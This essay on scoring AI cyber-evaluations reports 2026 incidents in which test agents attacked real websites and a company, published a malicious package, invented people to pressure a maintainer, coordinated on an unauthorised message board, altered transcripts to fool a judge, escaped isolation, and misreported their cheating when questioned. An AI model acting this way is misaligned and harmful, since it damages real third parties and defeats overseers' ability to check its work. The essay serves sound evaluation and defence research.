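The biggest difference between ImpossibleBench and impossible ExploitGym tasks is what a pass means. An impossible coding task leaves the model no honest way to pass, so a high pass rate on ImpossibleBench shows that the model ignores its instructions. On an impossible ExploitGym task, the assigned flaw may be useless while the program contains another that the agent can exploit, so a high flag count on such tasks might show that the agent is very good at finding vulnerabilities.

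Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by asking for human help if they found an error in the task. With this option, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The experiment would be worth repeating with hacking tasks. An ExploitGym agent could have a similar option to report that it considers the assigned flaw unexploitable. The evaluator could record that answer, then let the agent look for another way in and score that separately.

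## When the route leaves the test environment

An agent that can't break into its target may look for a way to win outside the test. In 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real websites, tried to deceive real software developers and broke into a company that hosts AI models. The developers and institutes running the tests had not authorised any of this. They treated these events mainly as security failures, but they also had to decide what to conclude about the models from the runs.

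### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular, the company behind the SOLVE ratings, also runs CTF-style tests for AI developers. In one test, the fictional company the agent had to attack shared its name with a real website. Irregular had meant to keep the test off the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained credentials and a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

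OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case from Irregular's tests five days later. The instructions also stated that the model had no internet access. The model attacked a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and then operated the site with credentials it found.

These agents were in much the same position as the bookshop player who mistyped an address and attacked a neighbouring team's shop. The real website held no flag, so attacking it could not earn any points. If the run ended without a flag, an automatic check would record a failure, but Claude had struggled to reach the simulated company, so this would be weak evidence that it couldn't have hacked it. The successful attack on the real company isn't strong evidence of skill either, because Anthropic says Claude used only basic techniques in its three incidents,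 such as exploiting weak passwords.

The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on a public Python package registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. Early in the run, the model reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

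Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. So few runs would hardly affect a success rate. The open connection could have affected scores less visibly, because agents could have used it to read about techniques or download tools that the test was supposed to withhold. Anthropic does not report how often that happened.

### Internet access without instructions for using it

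In its late July tests, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. Each agent had to break through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

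According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI did not tell the agents how they could use their internet access. It also did not tell them not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope.

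Given the missing instruction, an agent could reasonably assume it was free to download a tool or read a write-up. It is much harder to see how a list of simulated networks could leave it free to deceive a stranger on the real internet. AISI doesn't accept the faulty prompt as a full explanation either, since some agents went out of scope despite having everything they needed for the intended solution.

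Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are unreliable because the runs affected each other, so later agents faced a different problem from earlier ones, as CTF players do when they share a server. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

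### Agents that expected a judge

The largest incident also took place in July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents based on several models. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's first account, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers.

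Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts and messages, and came to a different conclusion about the motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

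The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been assigned a flaw that nobody could exploit. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a general way to produce the flag for any task. If scoring had only counted flags, they could have submitted theirs and finished. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without exploiting the assigned flaw.

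The agents spent the next few days trying to make an illegitimate capture look legitimate, either by deceiving the scoring system or by changing the records it would use. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal its answers.

As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented the judge in this experiment, so the agents' flags would have counted. If the agents had known this, they could have passed many impossible tasks. Expecting a check seems to have deterred them from claiming credit they hadn't earned, which is a good reason to have one. But it also shifted their attention from the target to the evidence.

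The message board would have inflated scores even for an evaluator who ignored every attempt to cheat, because some agents, including teams working on the same task, cooperated on the intended solutions. Suppose a model can solve a task in one run out of ten. If ten runs are independent, its expected success rate is 10%. If all ten agents share what they learn, and one solution is enough for all of them, the expected rate is the chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A judge reading any of the successful transcripts would correctly find that the agent had used the assigned flaw, so the strict count would include every one of them and greatly overstate what the model can do alone.

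### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A judge can only assess the route shown in the record. METR evaluated transcripts from agents that had joined the message board and found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of them, though every alteration it saw was small. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so it may have missed some changes.

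Checking a judge against human reviewers doesn't protect against an agent altering the evidence. The GPT-5.5 judge matched ExploitGym's human reviewers perfectly, but both relied on evidence from the same runs. If an agent had altered that evidence convincingly, the judge and the reviewers would probably have made the same mistake and still agreed. A second judge using the same evidence would have the same weakness.

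The software that records an attempt therefore needs to run outside the agent's environment and store its records where the agent can't change them. Evaluators also need a second record from a different place, such as the bookshop server's own list of requests. If the transcript shows an SQL injection but the server recorded only a request for backup.sql, the evaluator can't trust the transcript.

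AISI's July incident shows how useful a second record can be. The evaluation team read what the agent had been doing only after AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Anthropic says reviewing network logs more thoroughly could have helped reveal its own incidents sooner.

A judge should rely mainly on the commands that the agent ran and their effects, because the agent's own account is unreliable. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that the models wrote while they worked often did not mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

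If an agent damages its record, the evaluator can no longer tell which route it took. Discarding the run would reward the agent for tampering, just as discarding runs that use shortcuts rewards agents for taking them. It is safer to count the run as a failed attempt and report the tampering separately.

### Separate scores for capability and scope

In September, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would repeat the behaviour it had seen in July, this time in a simulation that could not affect live systems. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target gets from someone else. As in July, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

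Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack outside its scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then tried clearer instructions, which limited the agents to a named set of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

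OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models only on capability. The table also includes AISI's earlier count of attempted cheating, with the rates that The Decoder published.

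| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: success in Irregular's simulated network attacks | Not given | 94% | 100% |
| Capability: success in Irregular's vulnerability and exploitation tasks | Not given | 85% | 100% |
| Scope: attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests | 11.4% | 12.6% | Not given |
| Scope: completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
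| Scope: went beyond the target in OpenAI's tests | Not given | 48% | 0% |

Astra scores higher than Sol in both capability rows, but the scope rows differ on which model is more likely to go out of bounds. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. The post points out that Astra's perfect result came from a test modelled on ExploitGym, while in more realistic work settings it did only two to three times better than Sol. The pattern fits that explanation, but the tests also differ in other ways. AISI's main figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could come from Astra being better at completing the attacks it starts.

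Skill probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the older models. These included creating fake identities and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, neither of which is especially difficult. Evaluators would need to publish attempts as well as completed attacks to separate willingness from skill.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its targets are real, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

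A single score that combines capability with scope would hide these differences. Suppose three agents each attempt the bookshop challenge 100 times and are allowed to attack only the shop's server.

| Agent | Runs that won the flag within scope | Runs that attacked something else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 0 |

If the evaluator subtracts a point for every out-of-scope run, B and C both score 30, even though B hacked the shop twice as often and C never attacked anybody else. A company choosing an agent to test its own systems might well accept C and refuse B, while a government worried about attackers would care more about B's 60 flags. Evaluators can serve both by reporting the number of flags and the number of out-of-scope runs separately.

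A scope score also needs to account for opportunity. Every agent would have a perfect record in a test with no way out, and an agent too weak to attack anything would have one in any test. The most informative test gives agents a realistic chance to go out of scope in a simulation where they can't do harm, as AISI's test did in September.

### Whether an attack on the environment should count

An attack on the test environment should not earn credit for the task. The agent hasn't done what the task was meant to measure, and other models may not have had the same opportunity. If developers use the scores to choose or train models, credit would also encourage such attacks.

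But the same attack may be the best evidence of capability in the run. Under the strict count, an ExploitGym agent with an impossible task scores zero. In July, some agents with impossible tasks helped break out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and enter part of a real company's production systems. A developer checking whether its models can carry out serious attacks would be badly misled by the zero alone. In a much milder 2024 case, OpenAI's o1-preview captured a flag through the test's own infrastructure.

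The evaluator still has to judge how much skill the attack took. Claude's break-ins during Irregular's tests relied on basic techniques and add little to what its developer already knew. The Hugging Face intrusion was much harder, but it is difficult to attribute to any one model because hundreds of agents shared their work over several days. METR says they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so one agent might manage far less. AISI's most serious case failed because the maintainer rejected the code, so it is better evidence of what Mythos 5 was prepared to try than of what it could achieve.

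These incidents also make it harder to compare models fairly, because they occur only where containment is weak or the internet is open. A model whose evaluator seals its tests properly will have fewer of them. An attack on the environment can therefore justify raising an estimate of a model's capability, but the absence of one doesn't justify lowering it.

### When the test is to blame

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. It has a good case for the early part of each run. Claude had been told there was no internet access and had no list of permitted targets. Hacking tests also often include realistic details, so a convincing website was not clear evidence that Claude had left the simulation. Anthropic thinks a clear list of what was in scope would probably have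 kept Claude off the internet altogether.

The argument is weaker for what happened later. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company's system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic accepts that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the test set-up instead of its models, though it published the details that count against them.

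A fair scope score could hold the evaluator responsible for what happened before the agent had good evidence that its target was real, and the model responsible for what happened after. Opus 4.7 would fail, and the internal research model would pass, though Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner. Mythos 5 is harder to score because it reached the right conclusion early and then reasoned itself out of it. Three incidents are too few to rank the models, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison.

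Evaluators have often failed to notice that their instructions were vague until an agent misused them. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, described AISI's July incident as the institute having "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the evaluator. AISI has accepted part of that responsibility. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, along with extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

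As the September simulation suggests, an evaluator can measure how much the wording matters by running the same task once with vague instructions and once with an exact list of what is in scope. Any fall in out-of-scope attacks between the two is probably due to the wording, and the attacks that remain count against the model. Help Net Security reports that Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI clarified the instructions but gives no rate, so the size of the effect isn't clear.

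In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plain "no" would have made the result easier to interpret, because any attack after that would clearly have violated instructions.

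A fault in the test can also change what a score means even when no agent leaves the scope. The Zero Energy range had no internet access, but according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The two Astra models' solves therefore show that an agent with access to a hardened network's internal systems can take control of the network without being given a password, but not that it could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.
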